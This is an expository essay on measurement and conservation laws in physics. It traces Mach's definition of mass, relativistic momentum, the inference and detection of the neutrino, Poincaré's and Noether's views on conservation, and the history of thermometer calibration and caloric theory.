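Suppes (1954), in *Some Remarks on Problems and Methods in the Philosophy of Science*, noted that every set of axioms for weighing assumes that if A balances B and B balances C, then A balances C, and that no actual balance obeys this rule. If B is 0.6 milligrams heavier than A, and C is 0.6 milligrams heavier than B, a balance that cannot detect differences smaller than 1 milligram will show A equal to B and B equal to C, but it will tip when A is weighed against C. Experimenters can therefore check the rule only to within the error of their instruments, and they need some idea of that error before they can say the rule has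 failed.

### Isolated bodies and unaccelerated observers

Mach's definition applies to two bodies with nothing else acting on them, and no such pair exists. Suppes thought this made the proposal "useless" as an instruction for measuring. He also cited a proof that mass cannot be defined, in the logician's strict sense, from the other basic notions of mechanics. One reason to expect this is that, as Fry and Musielak observe, a body on which nothing acts follows the same path whatever its mass, so its mass cannot be determined from its motion.

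The practical objection is the weaker of the two. Zanchini and Barletta define an isolated pair without mentioning force, as one in which either body would move at constant velocity if the other were far away. A laboratory can come close to this. If two balls touch for a thousandth of a second, gravity changes their velocities by only about a centimetre per second. The Austrian physicist Heinrich Streintz had complained that only astronomers could make Mach's comparison. In a later edition of *The Science of Mechanics*, Mach replied that bodies also accelerate each other in collisions, through electric and magnetic forces, and when a string over a pulley joins them.

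The measured mass ratio also depends on whether the observer accelerates during the collision. If the observer of the collision with changes of −6 and +2 is in a vehicle that speeds up by 1 to the right while the bodies are in contact, the changes appear to be −7 and +1, which gives a mass ratio of 7 instead of 3. Mach's definition therefore works only in an inertial frame, the frame of an observer who is not accelerating. Nielsen admits that he tacitly assumes one. Zanchini and Barletta define it as a frame in which any body far from everything else keeps a constant velocity. Mach, who rejected Newton's absolute space, measured motion relative to the fixed stars. Saunders (2013), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, argues against the common view that Newton's theory needs inertial frames, but anyone who applies Mach's formula to one pair of bodies still needs to know whether the observer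 is accelerating.

The definition has a serious problem when nobody can study the bodies two at a time, as with a cluster of stars. An astronomer observes the three components of each star's total acceleration, so *n* stars give 3*n* numbers. But Mach's ratios require the *n*(*n* − 1) separate shares that each star contributes to the acceleration of each other star. *Mach's principle and the origin of the quantum phenomenon* (2012) points out that the unknowns outnumber the equations once there are more than four bodies. With five there are 20 unknowns and 15 equations. Narlikar (1939), in *The concept and determination of mass in Newtonian mechanics*, argued that a closer analysis of gravitation closes two gaps that Pendse had found in Mach's account. A law of gravitation reduces the number of unknowns because it states how each share depends on distance. But anyone who uses it is no longer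 defining mass from motions alone, and Mach had insisted that his concept of mass contained no theory.

Alfred North Whitehead raised a different worry. If force is defined as mass times acceleration, Newton's law *F* = *ma* becomes *ma* = *ma*, and he could not see how an important science could come from that. Nielsen answers that nothing follows from the definition alone. The discovery was that *ma* depends only on the distances between the bodies, which might not have been true.

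Others deny that Mach defined mass at all. *The Ontology and Semantics of Quantum Theory for Quantum Gravity* (2021) takes mass to mean resistance to acceleration, and the ratio to be only one way of finding its value. Albert Einstein's *Princeton Lectures* describe two definitions of a mass ratio, one from the accelerations that the same force produces and one from the forces that the same gravitational field exerts. Bridgman's rule would make these two separate concepts. Very accurate experiments by Loránd Eötvös found the two ratios equal, which classical mechanics could not explain. It is easier to see why this equality was a discovery if neither procedure is the whole meaning of "mass". Fry and Musielak quote the judgement that Mach's is "an acceptable operational definition of a theoretical construct", which fits the evidence better than his own description of it.

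### The formula that had to change

In Einstein's theory of relativity, one of the conditions on which the definition depended no longer holds. Every observer in steady motion measures the same speed of light, so velocities cannot simply be subtracted, as Huygens had done for his boat. If a body moves at *v*, an observer moving at *u* sees it move at (*v* − *u*)/(1 − *uv*), with speeds given as fractions of the speed of light.

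Two identical bodies, each of mass *m*, approach each other at velocities +0.6 and −0.6 and stick together. To an observer midway between them, the joined body is at rest and the total momentum is zero throughout. A second observer travels with the right-moving body before the collision and continues at the same velocity afterwards. To this observer, the other body approaches at −1.2/1.36, or about −0.88, and the joined body moves at −0.6. Total mass times velocity is then about −0.88*m* before the collision and, if the joined body has mass 2*m*, −1.2*m* after it.

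Physicists could have concluded that momentum is not conserved at high speeds. They changed the formula instead, to

*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²),

where *p* is momentum and *m* is now the rest mass, meaning the mass that an observer moving with the body would measure. For the approaching body, 1/√(1 − *v*²) is 2.125, so the momentum before the collision is −1.875*m*. The joined body's factor is 1.25. A rest mass of 2*m* would give it a momentum of only −1.5*m*, and it needs a rest mass of 2.5*m* to bring the total back to −1.875*m*.

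| | Seen from midway | Seen from the right-moving body |
|---|---|---|
| Velocities before | 0.6 and −0.6 | 0 and −0.88 |
| Velocity after | 0 | −0.6 |
| Old momentum, before and after | 0 and 0 | −0.88*m* and −1.2*m* |
| Relativistic momentum, before and after | 0 and 0 | −1.875*m* and −1.875*m* |
| Sum of rest masses, before and after | 2*m* and 2.5*m* | 2*m* and 2.5*m* |

The extra 0.5*m* is the energy of the collision. Leibniz had said that when soft bodies collide, the lost living force goes into their small parts. In relativity, that energy adds to the mass of the joined body. The effect is tiny in daily life. If two one-kilogram lumps of clay collide head-on, each moving at 10 metres per second, their combined mass grows by about a trillionth of a gram.

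Lewis and Tolman, in *The Principle of Relativity, and Non-Newtonian Mechanics* (1909), showed that the new formula follows from conservation. They imagined two experimenters passing each other at high speed. Each throws an identical elastic ball sideways, at 1 centimetre per second by his own measurements, so that the balls meet and bounce straight back. The situation is symmetrical, so each experimenter measures a change of 2 centimetres per second in his own ball's velocity.

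But each also finds that the other's clock runs slow. Lewis and Tolman derived this from a beam of light bouncing between two mirrors. If the mirrors move sideways at 0.6 of the speed of light, the beam follows a slanting path 1.25 times as long, and since light always has the same speed, each crossing takes 1.25 times as long. Distances at right angles to the motion are the same for both experimenters. The first experimenter therefore works out that the other's ball changed its velocity by only 2/1.25 = 1.6 centimetres per second. If the two balls exchanged equal amounts of momentum, the other ball must have 1.25 times the mass of his own. Lewis and Tolman concluded that, in general, a body's mass grows with its speed by the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²).

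They said openly that they wanted to keep the conservation laws. In *The Second Postulate of Relativity*, Tolman described these as laws "which science has never in a single instance been forced to abandon". The new formula also had consequences outside the thought experiment, which helps answer a sceptic's objection that anyone can keep a law by redefining its terms. Walter Kaufmann's early measurements on fast electrons had agreed with the formula only roughly. Alfred Bucherer then measured the charge-to-mass ratio of electrons at various speeds, and his results matched the formula closely. Lewis and Tolman noted that this reading of the data assumed that an electron's charge does not change with its speed, and suggested that someone should examine the assumption more carefully.

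### Whether it is the same quantity

Newton's mass was the same for every observer, and the mass of a joined body was the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, these two properties belong to different quantities. Lewis and Tolman's mass still adds up, but it depends on the observer. Seen from the right-moving body, the colliding bodies have masses of *m* and 2.125*m*, and the joined body has a mass of 3.125*m*. Seen from midway, the total is 2.5*m* before and after the collision. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but the total rest mass grows from 2*m* to 2.5*m* in the collision.

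Mach's original ratio gives the mass that changes with speed. Measured from the right-moving body, the two velocities change by −0.6 and about +0.28, so the definition gives the approaching body 2.125 times the mass of its identical twin. Measured from the other body, the ratio is reversed. Zanchini and Barletta repair the definition by comparing the bodies at an instant when they have the same velocity, and by using the relativistic version of acceleration. The resulting mass equals the rest mass, which does not depend on speed. Physicists have therefore extended Newton's concept of mass in two ways, and Jammer, in *Concepts of mass in contemporary physics and philosophy*, treats whether rest mass is identical with Newton's mass as a delicate question.

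Momentum comes out the same, −1.875*m*, whether a physicist multiplies velocity by a mass that grows with speed or keeps the mass constant and puts the factor into the formula. At ordinary speeds the new formula gives almost exactly the old values. For a body moving at about 30 kilometres per second, as fast as the Earth goes round the Sun, the two differ by five parts in a billion. Fry and Musielak report the physicist Lev Okun's view that Newton's mechanics and relativity are comparable theories because rest mass becomes the same as Newtonian mass at low speeds.

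If "momentum" had meant mass times velocity, relativity would have shown that momentum is not conserved. Physicists instead kept the name for the quantity whose total stays the same, and treated mass times velocity as a very nearly right formula for it. This was justified because one new formula worked for all bodies at all speeds. If they had needed a separate correction for each collision, the law would have held only because they kept adjusting it.

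## Missing energy and momentum: how the neutrino was inferred

Relativity made physicists change the formula for momentum, but the new formula still used only the masses and speeds of bodies they could observe. Beta decay, in which a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and becomes a different nucleus, was a harder problem because energy went missing and no formula for the electron and the nucleus could account for it. In 1930 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying the energy away. Experimenters confirmed in 1956 that they had detected this particle, the neutrino.

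### The heat of radium E

When a body at rest breaks into two pieces, the conservation of energy and momentum fixes the speed of each. Suppose a spring drives apart two bodies of masses 1 and 3, always with enough energy that the sum of mass times speed squared is 12. Their momenta must cancel, so the lighter body has to move three times as fast as the heavier one, and only speeds of 3 and 1 give the right sum (9 + 3). Likewise, all the alpha particles (helium nuclei) from a given decay have the same energy, which corresponds to the mass lost in the decay.

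Physicists expected the same of beta decay. Ecker (2020) writes in *James Chadwick* that photographic plates seemed to show electrons with a few definite energies. In 1914 Chadwick, an English physicist working in Berlin, used Hans Geiger's new particle counter and found electrons of every energy over a wide range. Lise Meitner, who also worked on radioactivity in Berlin, doubted for more than a decade that the electrons left the nucleus with this range of energies. She argued that, because energy is conserved, they must all start with the same energy and lose varying amounts on the way out.

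Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 with radium E, now known as bismuth-210. Their paper, *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*, reports electron energies from 40,000 electronvolts or less up to 1,050,000, with a peak at 300,000. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.) They put the source in a calorimeter, a device for measuring heat, thick enough to stop every electron. Any energy an electron lost on its way out of the atom would still warm the calorimeter, so on Meitner's view each decay should produce 1,050,000 electronvolts of heat. If the electrons really left the nucleus with different energies, the heat per decay should match the average of the spectrum, about 395,000 electronvolts.

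They measured 344,000 electronvolts, according to the figures in *Relative-Velocity-Dependent Weber-type Models in Electromagnetism* (2008). This is only 13% below the spectrum's average, but far below its upper limit. Meitner and her colleague Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment with a better calorimeter and in 1930 reported 337,000 ± 20,000, according to *Gamow-Teller Decay of the T=1 54Ni* (2010). Gamma rays might still have carried the rest of the energy out of the calorimeter, but Meitner and Orthmann looked for them with special counters and found none. If every nucleus lost the full 1,050,000 electronvolts, about two thirds of the energy was unaccounted for.

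### Bohr's answer and Pauli's

When a quantity that should be conserved does not balance, either the conservation law is wrong or the total leaves something out. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the law. At the end of the 1920s he suggested that energy might be conserved only on average at the atomic scale, and Ecker notes that he held this view until at least 1932. *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) records Pauli's complaint in February 1929 that Bohr kept invoking "the Cambridge authorities" to support his ideas on the subject and never cited a published paper.

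In a letter of 4 December 1930 to physicists meeting in Tübingen, Pauli proposed "a desperate remedy": the nucleus emits a second particle along with the electron, and their energies always add up to the same total. *Majorana, the Neutron, and the Neutrino* (2017) gives the letter in English. With three bodies, the conservation laws no longer fix each speed. If another body of mass 1 joins the two on the spring, the original light body can leave at any speed from 0 to 3, while the other two move so that total energy and momentum are conserved.

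The conservation laws also restricted what the new particle could be. Electric charge already balanced without it, so the particle had to be neutral. Some electrons came out with nearly all the available energy, which left very little for the particle's mass. Angular momentum did not balance with the electron alone. An electron has a built-in angular momentum, or spin, of half a unit, while a nucleus with 210 constituents has a whole number of units both before and after the decay. A second particle with a spin of half a unit would balance the angular momentum.

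Pauli also hoped, wrongly, that his particle was a permanent part of nuclei and would solve a puzzle about nitrogen. Physicists thought that the nitrogen nucleus consisted of 14 protons and 7 electrons, but 21 half-units of spin cannot add up to the whole number they had measured. The neutron, which Chadwick discovered in 1932, solved the puzzle. A nucleus of seven protons and seven neutrons has 14 half-units, which can add up to a whole number. Pauli had called his own particle the "neutron", so it took Enrico Fermi's name "neutrino", which means "little neutron".

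If energy balances only on average, as Bohr proposed, a nucleus of radium E should lose about 340,000 electronvolts, the average energy of the electrons it emits. If a neutrino takes a share, as Pauli proposed, the nucleus should lose 1,050,000 electronvolts, the energy of the fastest electrons, which leave almost nothing for the neutrino. *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) notes that the upper end of the spectrum was at the energy that theory predicted. Bohr's proposal gave no reason for the spectrum to stop there. This was good evidence for Pauli's proposal, although nobody had yet detected a neutrino.

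### From recoil to the reactor

Momentum provided another check, because a nucleus at rest that emits only an electron must recoil in exactly the opposite direction with equal momentum. The Soviet physicist Aleksandr Leipunski tested this with a form of carbon that emits positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, and found that the momenta did not cancel. *Does Neutrino Really Exist?* describes his test, although its author rejects the neutrino.

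The momentum test is cleaner when a nucleus captures one of its atom's own electrons instead of emitting one. Beryllium-7 turns into lithium-7 this way, and the neutrino takes almost all the energy. An experimenter who cannot detect the neutrino sees an atom at rest start moving with nothing to push it. The decay releases 862,000 electronvolts, according to *The Present and Future Status of Heavy Neutral Leptons* (2022). A very light particle's momentum is its energy divided by the speed of light, and the atom recoils with equal momentum in the opposite direction. The atom's recoil energy is therefore 862,000² divided by twice its rest energy of about 6.5 billion electronvolts, or 57 electronvolts.

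A heavier neutrino with the same total energy would have less momentum. One with a rest energy of 300,000 electronvolts would give the atom only about 50 electronvolts of recoil energy. *First direct 7Be electron capture Q-value measurement* (2023) describes experiments that use superconducting sensors to look for such a shortfall, which would be a sign of physics beyond the accepted theory. The missing energy and momentum have to fit one particle with one mass, which would be a strange coincidence if no particle were there. But these experiments still rely on conservation of energy and momentum, so someone who doubted those laws could doubt the neutrino too.

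More independent evidence had to come from neutrinos reacting with something after they left the nucleus. *Symmetries and their breaking in the fundamental laws of physics* (2020) reports that Pauli believed nobody would ever observe one. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a nucleus's effective target area for a neutrino was less than 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. With a target that small, a neutrino would travel through more than a thousand light years of water, on average, before reacting with a hydrogen nucleus. *Neutrinos and Particle Physics Models* (2019) quotes a remark, made before anyone had detected the neutrino, that not everyone believed in it but almost everyone used it "as an aid in thinking about the beta-decay process".

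Neutrinos very rarely react with matter, so Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines worked beside a nuclear reactor, where beta decays release enormous numbers of them (strictly, of antineutrinos, their antimatter counterparts). An antineutrino that hits a proton can turn it into a neutron and a positron. The positron soon meets an electron, and the two annihilate, producing a pair of gamma rays. The neutron drifts for a few microseconds until a cadmium nucleus captures it and gives off more gamma rays. Few other events produce two bursts of gamma rays at that interval. Cowan and Reines reported a first, uncertain signal in 1953, which met with scepticism, and published their confirmation in 1956. They had detected the neutrino by its effect on a proton, without relying on the energy missing from the decay that produced it.

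### Poincaré's objection

In a 1904 lecture, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had described something uncomfortably like the neutrino, as an example of how not to save the law of conservation of energy. Pierre Curie had put radium in a calorimeter and found that it continuously gave off a great deal of heat. One explanation was that radium collected energy from an unknown radiation that filled space and passed through every other substance without affecting it. Poincaré (1906), in *The Present and the Future of Mathematical Physics*, called this explanation "non-verifiable and hence irrefutable". Because the radiation could supply any amount of energy, it would also explain any discrepancy that experimenters found later, and nobody could use the law to work out how much energy to expect.

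He contrasted this with William Ramsay's idea that radium was changing into something else and using up a large but limited store of energy, which would last 1,250 years. Ramsay's figure was wrong, but it was specific enough to check.

Poincaré had the same worry about momentum. A radio transmitter with a curved mirror sends its waves in one direction and should recoil like a cannon, although no matter leaves it. Physicists could imagine hidden motions of the ether, the medium they thought carried light, to balance the recoil, but hidden motions could balance any visible motion. They adopted a more restrictive solution, in which light itself carries momentum and its energy determines how much.

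In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré took the argument further. In simple cases, energy is the only constant quantity that is the sum of one part depending only on the bodies' positions and another proportional to their speeds squared. With moving electric charges, energy can't be split this way, because position, speed and charge appear together in the same terms. Any function of a constant total, such as its square, is also constant, and Poincaré saw no general rule for deciding which of these to call energy. If the present state of the universe fixes its future, many combinations of its properties must stay constant anyway. Applied to the whole universe, the law therefore reduced to "There is something which remains constant", which he called "a kind of tautology".

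In *The Theories of Modern Physics*, a later chapter of the same book, he wrote that the law still asserts a real relation between the things physicists call energy, and so may be false. His test was that physicists have stretched the law too far when it stops helping them predict new phenomena. The neutrino passes this test, unlike radium's mysterious radiation. A neutrino from radium E could carry at most 1,050,000 electronvolts, it had to have a particular spin and charge, and physicists could calculate the recoil it caused. The difference was less clear in December 1930, because Pauli had a particle that accounted for the missing energy but no way of finding it. He held back from publishing the idea, which was probably wise.

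### Conservation in a single event

Bohr had already tried to weaken the conservation laws once, and experimenters had proved him wrong. In 1922 Arthur Compton found that X-rays lose energy when electrons scatter them, as if a particle of light, or light quantum, had struck the electron. Bohr did not believe in light quanta, and in 1924 he published a theory with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater that kept light as a continuous wave. In their theory, energy and momentum were conserved only on average over many events, not in each one. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) explains that no existing measurement contradicted this, because Compton had observed the scattered X-rays without detecting the electrons.

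If Compton was right, every scattered quantum should appear at the same moment as one recoiling electron. In the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, the wave scattered continuously and electrons shot out only occasionally, with no matching quantum. Walther Bothe and Geiger sent a narrow beam of X-rays through hydrogen, past two electrical counters with a thin aluminium window between them. One counter registered the recoiling electrons. The other registered scattered X-rays, which passed through the window and knocked electrons out of a platinum foil. They recorded both signals side by side on fast-moving film and counted how often the two came within a thousandth of a second of each other.

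The signals coincided so often that the odds against it were 400,000 to 1 on the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater. *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* dates these clear results to April 1925. Compton and Alfred Simon tested the conservation of energy and momentum with a cloud chamber, in which trails of droplets mark the paths of electrons. Bohr and his colleagues' theory allowed an electron to recoil in any direction, whereas colliding balls must leave at related angles. Compton and Simon found that energy and momentum were conserved.

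Bonolis writes that the work of Bothe and Geiger established "beyond doubt" that the conservation laws hold strictly in elementary processes. This is a little too strong, since they had tested only the scattering of X-rays, and Bohr could still reasonably question whether the laws held inside a nucleus. But the experiments are evidence against the charge of tautology, because physicists had a definite theory in which conservation failed and knew what they would see if that theory was true.

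### Counting hidden blocks

In *Conservation of Energy*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the law to a mother's count of her son's toys. The boy has 28 indestructible blocks, and his mother counts them every evening. One day she finds only 27, until the last one turns up under the rug. Another day there are 26, because two have gone out of the window, and once there are 30, because a friend has left some of his own. When the boy refuses to let her open his toy box, she weighs it, knowing that it weighs 16 ounces empty and that each block weighs 3. He also throws blocks into dirty bathwater, which is normally 6 inches deep and rises a quarter of an inch for each block. If she can see 20 blocks, the box weighs 31 ounces and the water is 6¾ inches deep, she concludes that five blocks are in the box and three are in the bath, for a total of 28.

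Feynman then removed the blocks from his analogy. Physicists have formulas like the ones for the box and the bath, covering heat, motion, electricity and so on, but they have never seen a block of energy. They always get the same number when they add up the results, but Feynman said that "we have no knowledge of what energy is".

The parable also shows how the conservation law avoids Poincaré's tautology. If the mother could choose a new weight for a block each evening, she could always reach 28. But every block weighs 3 ounces, so a count of 27 means that she has missed one or that the rule is wrong. Feynman's remark is less hopeless than it sounds, because he meant only that physicists have no picture of a substance or mechanism behind the formulas. Cronbach and Meehl held that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. On that view, physicists know a great deal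 about energy.

### Noether's theorem

In 1918, the German mathematician Emmy Noether had found a reason for conservation laws. *E. Noether's Discovery of the Deep Connection Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws* traces her paper to unresolved questions about energy in Einstein's general theory of relativity. Her theorem connects conserved quantities with symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics unchanged. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same in every place, and energy because they are the same at every time. *Colloquium* (2019) describes these conditions as "no preferred location" and "no preferred time".

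A simple case shows how this works for momentum. Let two particles sit on a line at positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let their potential energy *U*, such as the energy of a spring between them, depend only on their separation, *x*₁ − *x*₂. Now shift both particles by the same small distance *d*. The separation hasn't changed, so neither has *U*. But shifting a particle by *d* changes the potential energy by −*Fd*, where *F* is the force on that particle. The two changes must therefore cancel:

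−*F*₁*d* − *F*₂*d* = 0, and so *F*₁ + *F*₂ = 0.

Force is the rate at which a particle's momentum changes. If the forces on two particles add up to zero, one gains momentum exactly as fast as the other loses it, and the total stays the same. Newton assumed that action and reaction are equal and opposite, but here it follows because only the separation between the particles matters.

Suppose that *U* is the square of the separation and that the particles are at 5 and 2. The forces are then −6 and +6. If *U* also depended on the first particle's position, through an extra term equal to *x*₁, the forces would be −7 and +6, and the total momentum would fall by 1 in each unit of time. Similarly, a falling ball's potential energy depends on its height, and the ball gains downward momentum that nothing balances if the Earth is left out. When the Earth is included as the second particle, the energy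 depends only on the distance between the two, and the total momentum is constant again.

Noether's own proof is more general and does not start from forces. It covers any laws that follow from a principle of least action, in which a single expression, added up over time, determines how things move. For slow bodies, that expression is kinetic energy minus potential energy. The theorem also gives the formula for the conserved quantity, which for momentum is mass times velocity in Newton's mechanics and the relativistic formula in Einstein's. Poincaré lacked a general rule for picking out energy from the other conserved quantities, and the theorem provides one.

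Noether's theorem doesn't explain why the laws of physics are the same everywhere. *Colloquium* describes symmetries and conservation laws as implying each other, so a physicist could equally treat the conservation of momentum as evidence that space is uniform. The theorem was 12 years old when Pauli wrote his letter, but it couldn't have settled the argument over beta decay, because it doesn't specify which particles exist and Bohr doubted that nuclei obeyed the kind of laws it assumes.

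Most quantities that scientists measure are not conserved. Temperature is not, so the makers of early thermometers had no fixed total to check their readings against. Many later investigators, however, believed that heat itself was a conserved substance, which they called caloric.

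## Temperature and heat: thermometers before thermodynamics

The user of a glass thermometer infers the temperature from the height of a liquid. Early makers usually marked the tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. This gives correct temperatures only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, and nobody can check that without a thermometer they already trust.

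Thermometers marked in this way gave different readings depending on the liquid inside. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. When mercury reads 25, alcohol reads 22 and water reads 5. Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, his version of the coordination problem. In his history, experimenters never eliminated the circularity, but they reduced it over about two centuries.

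### Fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. They then built thermoscopes, which show warmth by the rise and fall of a fluid but have no numbered scale. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct it. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Caves feel cooler in summer than in winter, but Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that they are warmer in summer.

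Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. An imperfect standard helps people build a better one, which then corrects the first. The new standard doesn't follow logically from the old one and may contradict it in places, but must agree with it well enough to count as its successor.

To put numbers on a thermoscope, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. The NYU notes list proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the heat of the blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. According to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*, about 30 scales were in use in the mid-eighteenth century.

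The freezing and boiling points of water eventually became the standard fixed points, but the boiling point was hard to establish. When the Royal Society appointed a committee to study the problem in 1776, the boiling points marked on thermometers by the best makers differed by 2 or 3 degrees Fahrenheit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and the committee set a standard pressure. The way the water boiled also seemed to matter. A thermometer made in the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to George III, marks about 204°F as the point where water "begins to boyle" and 212°F as the point where it "boyles vehemently".

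Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan member of the committee, had already found that water heated slowly in a narrow-necked flask could reach 103°C. He suspected that dissolved air made ordinary water boil at a lower temperature, so he tried to remove it by shaking a flask of water for four weeks. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* reports that this water reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) describes repeating such experiments. He found that the boiling temperature differed by more than 3 degrees between vessels of different materials, and that water with most of its air removed reached 108 or 109 degrees.

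De Luc's thermometer had been marked on the assumption that water boils at a fixed temperature, but a maker needs only one arrangement that reliably gives the same temperature. The committee found that the steam above the water did this. Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, had a theory of why the steam should keep a steady temperature when the water did not. De Luc was unconvinced and wrote to him, "Let us then, Sir, proceed with immediate tests without dwelling on causes". The committee recommended steam without agreeing on why its temperature was steady.

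Steam turned out to be a good choice of fixed point. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how François Marcet found in 1842 that steam from water at over 105°C was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. It also describes how the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken later discovered that steam in dust-free air can cool below the steam point and stay steam. The steam point had been steady partly because ordinary air is dusty. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, quotes Chang's conclusion that if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured". That does not make them arbitrary, because agreement alone could not have made the temperature of steam steady.

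### De Luc's mixtures

Two fixed points leave open what happens between them. De Luc proposed mixing equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points in an insulated vessel. The mixture should then be exactly halfway between the two, and the best thermometer is the one that reads halfway. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between the fixed points, halfway was 40. He published these readings in 1772:

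| Liquid in the thermometer | Reading when the calculated temperature was 40 |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

De Luc tested the rest of the scale by mixing hot and cold water in other proportions, and found that mercury was off by at most 1.4 degrees. He concluded that nature had certainly given us mercury for making thermometers.

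De Luc's calculation assumed that no heat appears or disappears in the mixing, and that water's specific heat is constant, so each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. If the specific heat instead rose steadily and were 20% greater at 100°C than at 0°C, the hot water would give up more heat for each degree it cooled than the cold water needed for each degree it warmed. The mixture would then settle at about 52.3°C instead of 50°C, and a perfect thermometer would fail De Luc's test.

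Measuring whether the specific heat of water changed with temperature required a thermometer known to be even. The chemist John Dalton argued in 1808 that mixing hot and cold water reduces their total volume and so their capacity for heat, which would make the mixture warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, a French mineralogist, had argued from a rival theory of heat that the mixture would be cooler. We now know that the specific heat of water varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was a good one. But he could not have shown this to Dalton, who wrote that until the point was settled it was "of little use" to mix hot and cold water.

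### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that required almost no theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He called this comparability, and tested for it by varying details that should not affect the reading, such as the kind of glass.

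| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The mercury thermometers agreed at 100 degrees, where Regnault had set them to agree, but differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. He also compared air thermometers containing air of different densities. At the freezing point, the air pressure was 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. At the highest temperature in his comparison, they read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

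A psychologist would call this a test of reliability, harder than giving the same questionnaire twice because Regnault deliberately built his instruments differently. The test assumes only that an object cannot have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it, although we cannot make sense of a physical quantity that violates it.

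Passing the comparability test does not prove that a thermometer is right. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C and then expands, so a water thermometer reads about the same at 0°C as at 8°C. Well-made water thermometers would agree with each other but still be wrong. The test also can't be used to choose between two types of thermometer that both pass it. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read about 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer near 320°C. If thermometers filled with that gas agree among themselves as well as air thermometers do, comparability gives no reason to prefer either type.

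Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to measure the air temperature in its thin connecting tubes. This was fairly safe because the tubes held little air and never got very hot, which kept the errors small, and because he was testing whether the final readings agreed.

In 1837, Claude Pouillet compared different types of thermometer to find the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer cannot measure. According to the NYU notes, a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current from a junction of two metals, gave −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Pouillet had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer in a very cold paste. Each method depended on an assumption he could not prove, but because the assumptions concerned different things (the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and an electric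 current), they were unlikely to all produce the same error.

### Heat as a conserved substance

Usable thermometers let investigators distinguish heat from temperature. A bathtub of water and a cup of water can both be at 40°C, but the bathtub takes far more heat to warm. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black found that ice at its melting point absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. Many people explained these facts by saying that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that could flow between bodies or remain in them without raising their temperature, but could not be created or destroyed.

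In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace described an instrument that measured heat by the ice it melted. They put a hot object in a basket surrounded by ice, with a second layer of ice outside to absorb the warmth of the room. Once the object had cooled to the freezing point, they weighed the water that had run out of the inner layer. A kilogram of water cooling from 100°C to the freezing point melts about 1.25 kilograms of ice. A kilogram of iron cooling over the same range melts about 0.135 kilograms, so the specific heat of iron is 0.135/1.25, or about 0.11 times that of water. Lavoisier and Laplace also found that melting ice takes as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 75 degrees, compared with the modern figure of about 80.

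Lavoisier later put caloric on his list of chemical elements, but his joint memoir with Laplace left open whether heat was a fluid or a motion of small particles. Under either view, the calculation requires only that the heat the object loses equals the heat the ice gains. This is very nearly true in an ice calorimeter, because hardly any mechanical work is done there. Ice shrinks when it melts, so the atmosphere does about 9 joules of work on each kilogram, while melting it takes about 334,000 joules. The measurements were sound because the instrument excluded nearly all the effects that would have shown that heat is not conserved.

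Caloric theory was less successful outside calorimetry. The Scottish physician William Irvine held that the total caloric in a body is its heat capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero, the point at which it would have none. On this view, ice absorbs heat as it melts because water has a larger heat capacity. The heat absorbed must equal the increase in capacity multiplied by the absolute temperature, so measuring the heat and the two capacities gives absolute zero. With modern figures, water has a capacity of 1, ice has a capacity of about 0.5, and melting takes 80 units of heat, so absolute zero would be 80/(1 − 0.5) = 160°C below freezing. Irvine's own figure was −900°F. If the theory were right, every experiment should have given the same value. According to *Inventing Temperature*, Lavoisier and Laplace got results between −600 and −14,000°C, and Dalton's also varied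 by thousands of degrees.

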